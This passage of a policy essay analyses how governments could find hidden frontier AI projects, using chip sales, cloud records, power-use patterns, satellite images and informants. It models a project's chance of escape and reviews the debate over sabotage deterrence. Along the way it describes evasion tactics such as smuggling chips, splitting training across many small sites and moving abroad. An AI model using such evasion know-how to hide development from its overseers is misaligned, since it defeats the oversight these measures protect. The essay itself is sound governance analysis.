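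A private project would need advanced chips, which only a few firms can make. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory that AI chips require, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. American export rules apply to many of these chips even when a factory abroad makes them, because the design or the machinery uses American technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let two Gulf companies, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia, buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. A country can therefore have the money, land and electricity for a large data centre and still need Washington's permission to buy the chips.

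A company moving abroad could instead try to take its model with it. Copying the weights to another country takes little time, but the export letter to Anthropic also covered sending models abroad, which shows how officials would try to stop this. If the copy got out anyway, the company would have a working system but too few chips to improve it quickly. A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs about 120 megawatts, so the company couldn't hide one in a small office.

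Small countries also find it hard to refuse a great power. In December 2022 the Bahamas arrested Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, at the request of the United States and sent him there nine days later to face criminal charges. An AI developer might have broken no law, but a government that thought its security was at stake could still charge the founders with export violations, threaten the host country with sanctions or cut off its supply of chips. It could also sabotage the project, which Harris and Harris say would be cheap.

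A large state such as China, India or France could resist more of this pressure from Washington. But a state strong enough to protect the company would also be strong enough to take it over, and would have the same reasons as Washington to do so. The developers would mostly be choosing which government might control their system. Manus did not have even that choice, because Chinese officials stopped its sale to Meta after it had moved to Singapore.

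A haven could still help a company that needed to delay other governments only briefly. If the company already had its chips in a friendly country and was weeks away from a breakthrough, it might finish before foreign courts and diplomats could act. Even in a haven, the plan would depend largely on secrecy, because it would work best if other governments did not know how close the company was.

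## How could a government find a hidden AI project?

Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that if a government only wants to keep track of the leading AI project, watching the few projects with the most resources may be enough. To stop all unauthorised work, it would have to watch far more people, because small groups and individuals can also make some progress. In the passage that Carrigan quotes, Bostrom added that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for AI projects. He expected them to start once prestigious scientists thought superintelligence might be close.

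Bostrom thought AI would be difficult to monitor because research on it "requires only a personal computer". He thought whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain into software, would be easier to monitor because it would need expensive equipment that a state could look for. Leading AI models now need expensive equipment too, in buildings that use as much electricity as a city, although some of the research can still be done on a single server.

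Much of the work on finding such buildings is about how countries could check each other's compliance with a future AI treaty. A government could use many of the same methods to find a hidden company on its own territory, and would have more legal power to use them.

### Following the chips

A government could start with sales records, because only a few companies make AI chips and their records should identify each chip's first buyer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. The US government could find most of that computing power by asking these five American companies to list their chips.

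Public information about the other owners is less complete. Of the 20.2 million chips, 4.5 million have no named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of these to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to others. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the most important of these others are probably smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius. Most of the chips without a named owner therefore belong to companies that don't publish their purchases, and a government that could read Nvidia's order book would be able to identify many of the owners.

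It is easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public sources show which buildings house only 15% of the 20.2 million chips. That figure apparently comes from an early version of Epoch AI's list of data centres, which covered 13 large American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The list now has 99 sites, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that it covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. A research group with no legal powers therefore roughly tripled its coverage in about a year.

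Sales records are much less useful for detecting smuggling, because a smuggled chip first appears in them as an ordinary sale to someone else. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They also suggest that police watch the repair trade and pose as buyers and sellers.

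Another idea is to have each chip prove where it is. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away, and several servers can narrow down its location. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the method fails if anyone extracts that key. It adds that existing chips lack the necessary software and that owners could decline to install it. The method would work better for new chips than for the millions already sold.

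### Cloud customers and compulsory reports

If a project rents its chips, the cloud company knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, also cites research that distinguishes training a model from serving users by the rhythm of a data centre's power use.

Checks on cloud customers miss projects that own their chips or rent them abroad. They can also miss a customer who divides the work among several providers. Banks have a similar problem with people who split up large deposits to avoid a reporting limit, so they look for patterns of smaller deposits as well as single large ones. A cloud company can look for similar patterns in its own records, but combining the records of competitors would take a government. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify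 their foreign customers and report those training powerful models. The proposal would not have caught a hidden American project, because it did not cover domestic customers.

A government can also require everyone with a large group of chips to report it. A secret project won't comply, but officials can compare the reports with sales records to look for chips that nobody reported. If a manufacturer sold 2,000 AI servers to a firm that reported none, inspectors could visit that firm first.

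Scher and colleagues propose a timetable for registering chips under their treaty. Governments would find every group of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding groups of 16 to 100 would take two years. The timetable assumes that governments have prepared in advance, so a government without that preparation would need longer.

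### Electricity

Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. A site with 100,000 chips needs about 130 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is roughly what 110,000 American homes use. No one can take that much power from a grid without the electricity company knowing, and the substation is visible in satellite images.

The same work will need less power as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement at about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, the 130 megawatts would fall to 130 ÷ 1.6³, or about 32 megawatts, after three years. Parshall's figures suggest slower progress. He calculates that a server Nvidia announced in late 2024 uses roughly half as much power as the H100 for the same work, and the H100 was then about two years old. If power use halves every two years, the same work would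 need about 46 megawatts after three years.

A site of either size would still be conspicuous. Better training methods could make a bigger difference. If the computing power needed for a given performance also keeps halving every eight months, the site would need about 1.4 megawatts instead of 32, roughly what a large hospital or hotel uses. This matters mainly to a government that wants to ban a certain level of ability, since the leading developers would be building more capable systems by then.

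Parshall tested how small a load a government could find on its own grid. Sixteen H100s with cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households, so he concludes that a project couldn't hide even that many behind a household meter. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average, but most of them, unlike AI chips, use much less at night.

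Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic. They think officials couldn't pick out a load of 100 kilowatts among millions of ordinary businesses, some of which, such as refrigerated warehouses, also run day and night. That would be true if officials looked only at the size of the bill, but the pattern of electricity use over the day excludes most of these businesses. Among buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts, Parshall found almost constant use in 0.8% of a measured sample and in practically none of a national model. Applied to the model's roughly 492,000 such buildings, these shares mean officials might have to visit anywhere from a handful to almost 4,000.

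Electricity companies already find loads of this size. At the peak, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at about 4,000 sites, each drawing some 20 to 40 kilowatts by Parshall's estimate. The utility, BC Hydro, cut the theft by more than 80%, partly by comparing the power entering an area with the total on its customers' meters. However, this comparison works because thieves bypass the meter, so an AI project that paid its bills would leave no gap between the two figures. The utility would have to recognise it from its pattern of use.

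Electricity records also reveal little about a small load that shares a connection with a much larger one, and they leave out sites that generate their own power, a problem Parshall sets aside. Those sites still need fuel, and in the United States they usually need an air-quality permit.

Searching these records can reduce people's privacy. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts to help them find cannabis growers, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sued. Sixteen H100 AI chips use about seven times that much power. Parshall notes that American law gives businesses less protection from searches than households, which would make a search for AI chips easier to defend.

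### Satellite and infrared images

Epoch AI distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. After the *New York Times* reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of one county, found a large area of freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes such images as a useful independent check on public lists of data centres, which vary in accuracy.

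The cooling equipment also gives an idea of a site's size. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on a Google building in Omaha and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit stated. But it once calculated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site after confusing two kinds of cooler.

Infrared images show waste heat, which helps analysts tell whether a site is running. They do not show what the machines are doing, and many factories give off heat too. Even with a perfect picture, Epoch AI sometimes can't tell which company is using a data centre.

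Satellites are best at finding data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software that searches satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four sites are too few to set a firm limit, and intelligence agencies have better images and more analysts. But larger sites are also physically easier to recognise, because 10,000 H100s need large cooling towers or chillers, which are rare on a building of that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

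Some large sites are also hard to recognise. A standard Amazon data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

### Money, messages and people

A project that spends billions of dollars has to pay chip dealers, builders and staff, and its bank can report unusual payments. Hiring may reveal more. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate of how many people worldwide have skills that matter to frontier AI. If several dozen of the best left their jobs for an unknown employer, their colleagues would talk about it.

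Researchers can also draw attention to a secret project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that their governments were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Looking for such gaps would work less well in AI, because the leading companies already publish little about their methods.

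Intercepted emails and calls can reveal a project's purpose, which photographs can't, but an agency has to know whose messages to read. It can't easily find a training run by searching internet traffic, because the heavy traffic between chips stays inside the building, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out.

The most useful source may be someone who works on the project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three main ways to check on AI projects, and satellite images as a weaker supplement. Governments could start using all three soon because they don't depend on new technology. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Lie detectors would not remove this uncertainty, because scientists have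 not shown that they are reliable for screening staff.

Rewards could make informants more likely to come forward. Scher bases this proposal on the American financial regulator, the SEC, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If a government seized $3 billion of hidden chips and paid the informant 10%, the informant would get $300 million. Suppose a project had 200 employees, and such rewards doubled each one's chance of talking in a given year from 1% to 2%. The project's chance of staying secret for a year would then fall from 13% to about 2%.

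### At home and abroad

Much of this depends on the power to demand records and enter buildings, which a government has only on its own territory.

| Source | At home | In another country |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Full records from sellers | Records of the government's own exporters |
| Cloud customers | Compulsory identity checks | Only customers of its own cloud companies |
| Electricity | Customers' meters | Power lines and substations visible from above |
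| Satellite images | A supplement to permits and visits | One of the few sources that need no permission |
| Messages | Usually requires a warrant | Fewer legal limits but harder access |
| Informants | Rewards, legal protection, interviews | Spies and defectors |
| Reports | Compulsory by law | Only under a treaty |

The United States is better placed than most countries to find AI projects abroad because its companies design most of the AI chips and own most of the large cloud services. It would know less about a project using Chinese chips in a building in China.

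A treaty could let a government use some of its domestic powers abroad. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that countries could check one another's data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That would mainly help with sites a country has declared. To find hidden ones, inspectors would need the right to visit undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its members a right to demand inspections at short notice, but Scher notes that no country has ever used that right.

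### One hidden site among 10,000 buildings

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose one of 10,000 candidate buildings contains a hidden AI project, and a test based on power use detects a real project 99% of the time but also flags 1% of buildings without one. The test will probably flag the hidden project, along with about 100 other buildings. Any particular flagged building therefore has only about a 1% chance of containing the project.

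A second test with the same accuracy, applied only to the flagged buildings, would leave about one false alarm and the real project, so each building still flagged would have about a 50% chance of being the project. A third test would raise that chance to 99%. This works only if the tests' errors are unrelated. A refrigerated warehouse uses power day and night and has large cooling units, so it could cause a false alarm in both an electricity check and a satellite check. An informant or a sales record would be a better second test.

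At home, 100 false alarms are a minor problem, because inspectors could visit every flagged building in a few weeks. False alarms are much more serious abroad, where a government may have to choose between ignoring the alarm and accusing or even attacking another country. The test would flag about 100 buildings even if there were no hidden project, so a long list of suspects is not evidence that one exists.

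### Smaller sites and scattered training

Detection gets harder as the smallest site worth finding shrinks, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If a test of sites above 0.1 megawatts missed 20% of real projects and wrongly flagged 5% of innocent sites, it would produce up to 1,500 false alarms.

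Spreading a training run over many sites lets each site be smaller. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, so they work best in one place. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites combine their changes from time to time. This takes some extra computing power, though nobody knows exactly how much for the largest models.

Each additional site gives inspectors another chance to find the project. Parshall calculated how many random inspections would give a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years, assuming groups of 16 chips hidden among about 235,000 possible American locations. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need 131 sites, so a random visit would succeed about once in 1,800 attempts. Reaching 95% would take roughly 5,300 visits, or 2,649 a year.

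| Operations in the training run | Sites needed | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 |

For comparison, the American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. The largest training runs of 2026 probably use about 10²⁷ operations, and a government could find a run that size with a small team. But if training methods keep improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated, in about four and a half years a run of 10²⁵ operations will produce a system as capable as one from today's largest runs. Finding that smaller run would take 90 times as many inspections as finding one of 10²⁷ operations.

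Parshall's two-year limit suits a world where a treaty has slowed AI down. A project racing to be first would have to finish sooner, so it would need more sites for a shorter time. Each visit would be more likely to find one, and the number of visits needed per year would stay about the same. The table also assumes that inspectors recognise every site they enter. If they missed half, they would need about twice as many visits. A government would also need the legal power to inspect ordinary businesses at random, a much bigger step than asking a few cloud companies for their records.

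### Watching the research itself

Bostrom's remark about the personal computer is more accurate for new ideas than for finished models. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s fit in a single server, which costs perhaps $240,000. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

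A hidden group would need to run large experiments to find out which of its ideas were worth using. Many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some important methods show their full benefit only at a large scale. Large experiments need more chips, which would make the group easier for a government to find.

Finding buildings doesn't help a government that already knows the company and wants to know how far its research has advanced. Scher lists 28 possible measures for enforcing limits on research. These include putting full-time inspectors inside AI companies, having an AI check the companies' code for forbidden research, making researchers register their plans in advance, and requiring several employees from different departments to sign statements that no forbidden work is under way.

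These measures would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and an inspector could still overlook the important experiment. Companies would also worry that inspectors might leak their methods.

AI is likely to take over much of this research, which would make it easier for a government to monitor companies that cooperate but harder to find a small group that doesn't. People would object less to a government recording everything an AI does at work than to it recording everything a person does. But AI researchers are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers, who are few in number and who gossip, change jobs and sometimes feel guilty about their work.

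### How governments have found secret programmes before

The Manhattan Project did not stay secret from the Soviet Union. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, were communists who spied mainly out of conviction. The Soviet Union received the design of the plutonium bomb twice and copied it for its first test.

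Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project well before Harry Truman, who got his first full briefing in April 1945, after becoming president. British and American investigators identified Klaus Fuchs as a spy only in 1949, several years too late to protect the bomb's design. They did so by decrypting old intercepted Soviet cables and matching two code names with his movements.

Foreign governments have had mixed success in finding other weapons programmes.

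| Programme | Work began | Discovery | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons under Biopreparat | About 1973 | 1989, when its scale became clear | A defector |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | Early 1980s | 1991 | Inspectors, after a war |
| Syrian reactor at Al Kibar | About 2001 | 2007, before it started | Intelligence, including photographs from inside |
| Iranian enrichment plant at Fordow | About 2006 | Made public in 2009, before it started | Intelligence |

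Inspectors visited Iraq regularly before 1991 but missed its secret weapons programme because they looked only at the sites it had declared. In 2003 the American and British governments made the opposite mistake and went to war over Iraqi weapons programmes that no longer existed.

Intelligence agencies found the last two sites in time because building them took years. A hidden data centre might take only one or two years to build, and a training run then takes months. An agency that needed three years to recognise a suspicious building would be early by the standards of nuclear weapons, but too late to find an AI project before it finished training.

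All these programmes belonged to states. There is no well-known case of a private group hiding a technology as important as nuclear weapons from its own government. This is only weak evidence that it can't happen, because few private groups have had the money to try, and a fully successful attempt would still be unknown.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo built a factory for the nerve gas sarin and used the gas in a deadly attack in June 1994. Later that year, police found traces of sarin near the cult's compound, which gave them both physical evidence and a suspect. They did not raid the compound until March 1995, two days after the cult had attacked the Tokyo subway.

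Volkswagen is a better comparison for a well-known company with something to hide. For about seven years it sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust during it. Regulators knew about the company, its factories and its cars, but not what the software did. University researchers began to expose the deception when they measured the exhaust of cars on the road. Outsiders could test the cars because anyone could buy one, but they can't buy an AI model that a company keeps for its own research.

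## Does better surveillance make government control more likely?

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik wrote that as government surveillance improves, private AI developers become less likely to stay hidden long enough to avoid a state takeover. He did not argue for this himself, but referred readers to Shulman's 2009 paper on arms control.

The abstract of that paper is largely about competition between countries. Shulman describes writers who want regulation to slow AI down, and critics who reply that regulation will fail because one country will allow what another forbids. Closer domestic surveillance does not address this objection, since the work can move to another country.

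Shulman and Armstrong discussed monitoring more directly in 2011 and thought it would be very hard. A nuclear weapon needs rare materials and large, specialised equipment, whereas they expected AI research to need only skilled people and computers. Checking that countries were keeping to an AI treaty would therefore take "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers throughout their territory. Catching a violation late would also help little, because a country that had secretly gone through an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore sanctions. However, they thought that if early AI systems gave some countries a decisive advantage, those countries might use the systems to enforce safety rules and slow down the later steps of AI development.

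Leading AI models now need data centres that are visible to satellites, so part of the work is easier to detect than Shulman and Armstrong feared. But Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes.

Tomasik's claim is right if nothing else changes. However, the AI advances that improve surveillance could also shorten the time a secret project needs, and a government that finds a project does not automatically control it.

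### From detection to control

To take over a hidden project, a government has to detect it, understand what it is, decide to act, and act before the project succeeds. Better surveillance mainly helps with detection. If a government detected half of all hidden projects and succeeded at each of the three later steps 70% of the time, it would take over 17% of them. Perfect detection would raise that to only 34%.

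An agency can have good information about a project and still misjudge it. American officials could read DeepSeek's published research long before January 2025. Yet senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations said the company's breakthrough had surprised them, according to a report cited in Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Arnold warns against judging a rival's progress mainly by its chips and data centres, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of using data can matter as much.

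Even an agency with a spy inside an AI company would be unsure how capable an unfinished model will be, because the developers themselves are poor judges of this. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that companies have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. A model can also improve considerably after training, when its developers add tools and better instructions.

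Officials who do understand the danger may still hesitate. Japanese police waited months to raid Aum Shinrikyo after finding traces of the nerve gas sarin near its compound, and AI may never provide evidence that clear. MIRI adds that governments may let private firms continue because they fear that interfering would spoil their country's chance of winning. American officials who found a hidden American project close to success might prefer to protect it.

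The last step depends on timing. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a government gets no warning if it detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model.

### A simple model of escape

A short formula shows how these delays interact with surveillance. Suppose a hidden project needs T years to succeed, and a government needs L years to react once it has detected the project. Detection is then useful only in the first T − L years. If surveillance exposes such projects at a constant rate of r per year, the chance of escaping is

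exp(−r(T − L)),

where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The chance of remaining hidden shrinks by the same proportion every month, as the number of atoms does in radioactive decay. A rate of 0.5 gives a 39% chance of detection within a year, and a rate of 1 gives a 63% chance.

| Detection rate (r) | Project length (T) | Reaction time (L) | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
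| 0.5 | 2 years | 6 months | 47% |
| 1 | 2 years | 6 months | 22% |
| 1 | 1 year | 6 months | 61% |
| 1.5 | 1 year | 6 months | 47% |
| 1 | 1 year | 3 months | 47% |

Doubling the detection rate cuts the chance of escape from 47% to 22%, as Tomasik would expect. But if AI also halves the length of the project, the chance rises to 61%, which is worse for the government than the original 47%. Halving the project leaves only six months in which detection is useful, down from 18, so the detection rate would have to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5, to keep the chance of escape at 47%. A project that takes less time than the government needs to react always escapes, however good the surveillance is.

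The government could also react faster. In the one-year case, cutting the reaction time from six months to three helps as much as raising the detection rate by half. The government would probably spend much of that time understanding the evidence and deciding what to do, since a company can obey an order within hours, as Anthropic did in June. Deciding in advance who may order a raid, and on what evidence, might save more time than buying satellites.

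Nobody has measured r for AI projects. The four foreign weapons programmes in the previous section's table stayed hidden for about 16, 9, 6 and 3 years, which is four discoveries in 34 years, or about 0.12 per year. At that rate, a two-year project would have an 84% chance of escaping a government that needed six months to react. The true rate may be even lower, because the sample leaves out any programme that nobody has found. A government has much stronger powers over a private group on its own territory, so a rate of 0.5 or 1 is plausible there, but that would be much higher than the rate intelligence agencies have achieved abroad.

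### What the formula leaves out

The detection rate will fall if hidden projects get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into keeping registered data centres from cheating, keeping new chips out of unregistered hands, and finding chips that are already hidden. As a last resort, inspectors can cut the power to a registered data centre, and governments can halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips. They have no such fallback against a site they don't know about. As the necessary computing power falls, finding hidden chips is therefore the first part of enforcement to become unworkable. If better training methods halved both the length of the project and the detection rate, taking r from 1 back to 0.5, the chance of escape would be 78%.

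Koopmanschap and Barten also give a reason to start tracking chips early. If a government tracks every new chip from the factory onwards, it has to search for hidden chips only once, because nobody can add to the hidden stock afterwards. They reviewed eight treaty proposals and found that most of the detail concerns cheating at registered sites, with less attention to new or hidden chips.

Some projects are easier to detect than others, so using an average detection rate understates the chance of escape. Suppose half of projects have a detection rate of 2 and the other half leave no trace. The average rate is 1, which would imply a 22% chance of escape for a two-year project. The actual figure is 52%, because all the untraceable projects escape, along with a few of the others. Doubling the rate for the detectable half would reduce the overall figure only to 50%. More of the same surveillance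 mostly catches careless groups sooner, so a government would do better to look for a new kind of evidence, such as reports from informants.

The formula also assumes that detection always leads to effective action. If officials acted on only half of the projects they detected, the chance of escape in the second row of the table would rise from 22% to 61%. Doubling the share of projects a government can detect would not help if it then acted on half as many of them.

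Leaving out deterrence makes surveillance look weaker than it is, since people who expect to be caught may never start. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research a crime under a treaty would reduce total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced. Surveillance would help make enforcement credible, and a project that had trouble recruiting staff would also take longer. But this kind of deterrence requires a ban, which the United States does not have.

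### A ceiling of a few percentage points

Better surveillance can make government control more likely only in cases where the first advanced AI system would otherwise come from an organisation the government doesn't know about. The government already knows about companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose hidden organisations would be first in 5% of cases if nobody looked for them, which is a guess and perhaps too high, given how many chips they would need. Even perfect surveillance could then raise the chance of government control by at most five percentage points.

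The realistic gain is smaller. Raising the detection rate from 0.5 to 1 reduces the chance of escape by 25 percentage points, and 25% of five points is about 1.2 points. Stopping a project also doesn't give the government control of advanced AI. If the police shut down the hidden group and an American company later built the first system, the government might have a 35% chance of controlling that system, the guess used earlier for American companies. The gain would then be less than half a point.

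This ceiling would be much higher if governments halted the known companies. Under a strict international pause, hidden projects might be the first to build advanced AI in half of all cases. The same improvement in surveillance would then prevent this in about 12% of all cases, instead of 1.2%.

The ceiling also doesn't apply to monitoring that shows how far a known company has progressed, since known companies account for the other 95% of cases. If a better view of their unreleased models changed the outcome in one of every ten such cases, it would shift the overall probability by nearly ten percentage points, about twice the effect of finding every hidden data centre. A government with a limited budget should therefore put inspectors inside the leading companies before it looks for hidden data centres.

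### How surveillance can backfire

Strict monitoring in one country gives developers a reason to work in another. Suppose a government doubles its detection rate at home from 0.5 to 1 per year, and half of the hidden projects respond by moving to countries where the rate is 0.25. With two-year projects and a six-month reaction time, 22% of the projects that stay would finish without being stopped, along with 69% of those that leave. The average is 46%, almost the same as the 47% before the increase. Advanced chips are hard to take abroad, so half is probably too high for large projects, but a small group that needed only a few servers could move easily.

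US law limits how officials may use their surveillance capabilities at home. In 1973 the director of the CIA ordered his staff to report any activities outside the agency's charter, an order Scher cites as a model for leaders who want to encourage whistleblowers. The activities they reported included illegal surveillance of Americans. The resulting scandal helped bring about a 1978 law that generally requires agencies to get a special court's approval before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence.

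The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can approve surveillance of a foreign power or its agents, which would not cover an American company with American investors. The police would need an ordinary warrant, which requires showing a judge probable cause to suspect a crime. Training a powerful model in private is not a federal crime, so investigators would have to find some other offence, such as smuggling chips, or rely on what cloud companies and electricity suppliers were willing to tell them. Congress could change this by making unregistered large training runs illegal, which would give judges a reason to approve searches even if surveillance technology did not improve.

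AI will help people find secret projects and also help people hide them. An agency could use it to compare millions of electricity bills, customs forms and job changes. A hidden group could use it to replace employees who might talk, invent convincing paperwork and work out how to divide a training run among many sites. Arnold writes in AI Frontiers that a government could also use AI in a disinformation campaign to make its progress look slower than it is.

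Daley distinguishes several forms of evasion that call for different responses. Finding a secret cluster of chips requires a search, while tracing a training run split among several companies or countries requires combining records. Neither method helps when better algorithms let a developer build a dangerous system with less computing power than the law requires anyone to report. In that case, the reporting threshold is out of date, even if the surveillance works perfectly.

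It isn't obvious whether the government or a group hiding a project gains more. The government has more data and more computers, but it has to search everywhere, while the group has to protect only itself. The group's main advantage is speed, since AI that shortens the project also gives the government less time to find it.

### When foreign spies find it first

A hidden project has to avoid detection by foreign intelligence agencies as well as its own government. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists this among the common objections to the idea that anyone could keep an intelligence explosion secret. If the home government and a foreign one each had an independent detection rate of 0.5, the combined rate would be 1, and the chance that neither found a two-year project in time would be 22%.

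But the foreign agency may not tell anyone. It could copy the model and let the work continue, or it might keep quiet to protect its sources. Jane Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) cites research showing that states hesitate to reveal a treaty violation when doing so would expose how they discovered it. Foreign surveillance therefore makes a project less likely to stay secret from everyone, but doesn't necessarily help the one government that could legally take it over.

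### Deterrence by sabotage

A foreign government that feels threatened could also attack the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival use superintelligence to achieve permanent dominance, and that a rival that expects sabotage has less reason to try. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that nuclear powers threatened during the Cold War.

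The strategy depends on each side watching the other's AI projects, both corporate and state-run. If spies found a dangerous project, their government would start with covert sabotage, perhaps by degrading a training run. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally attacks on other targets. Starting small gives the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AIs design their successors, as an example of what should trigger sabotage. The strategy also includes building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians.

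Critics doubt that spies could tell when to attack. Arnold imagines American officials who notice China stockpiling advanced chips and respond by sabotaging what turns out to be an ordinary cloud service. They could just as easily miss a new model design that really did put China ahead. Spying could also add to the tension, because an agent who copies files to measure a rival's progress looks the same as one who is stealing the technology.

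MIRI argues that the strategy is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a government can't tell when to carry out the threat. Sabotage may also only delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected just 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the war games the article describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped them.

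Others object to the analogy with nuclear deterrence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He adds that this strategy depends on striking first, while the Cold War was stable because neither side could gain by doing so. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also rejects the comparison, partly because a victim might not know who had sabotaged its project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat works only on leaders who already know about it and believe it, and that better chips and algorithms would probably make any arrangement temporary.

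In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. Intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects and prepare to disrupt them whether or not anyone adopts the strategy, and agreed warnings would make a mistaken attack less likely. They don't think a threat has to be precise, since American generals have deterred large cyberattacks on the power grid without saying exactly what would provoke a response. They also argue that it doesn't matter whether the victim can identify the saboteur, because the aim is to stop a project, not to punish anyone.

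Their argument that intelligence agencies would spy on secret AI projects is convincing, because spying costs little and is already the agencies' job. Their argument that a government could stop a project in time is weaker, because it depends on how long automated research takes to produce superintelligence, which they expect to be months to years. If a government needs a month to react, it has to detect the project within the first 11 months if the research takes a year, but within about two weeks if it takes six weeks.

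Sabotage could push a private company towards its own government, because a company can't defend itself against a foreign state's air force or best hackers, though it would not give the attacking government control over the system. State protection would probably bring vetting, guarded sites and access for officials, which are steps towards government direction of the project. But Hendrycks and colleagues, like Katzke and Futerman, warn that rivals would see a state project as a bid for dominance, which gives a government reason to increase its control quietly while the company still appears to be in charge.

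Mazarr would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, backed by better intelligence and by data centres that are hardened, dispersed and partly hidden. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the AI industry more resilient instead of slowing progress. But if both countries hid data centres, each would find it harder to gather the intelligence that Mazarr's plan also calls for. Having many small, unmarked AI sites in a country would also make it easier for a group there to hide from its own government.

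### Better monitoring can prevent a treaty

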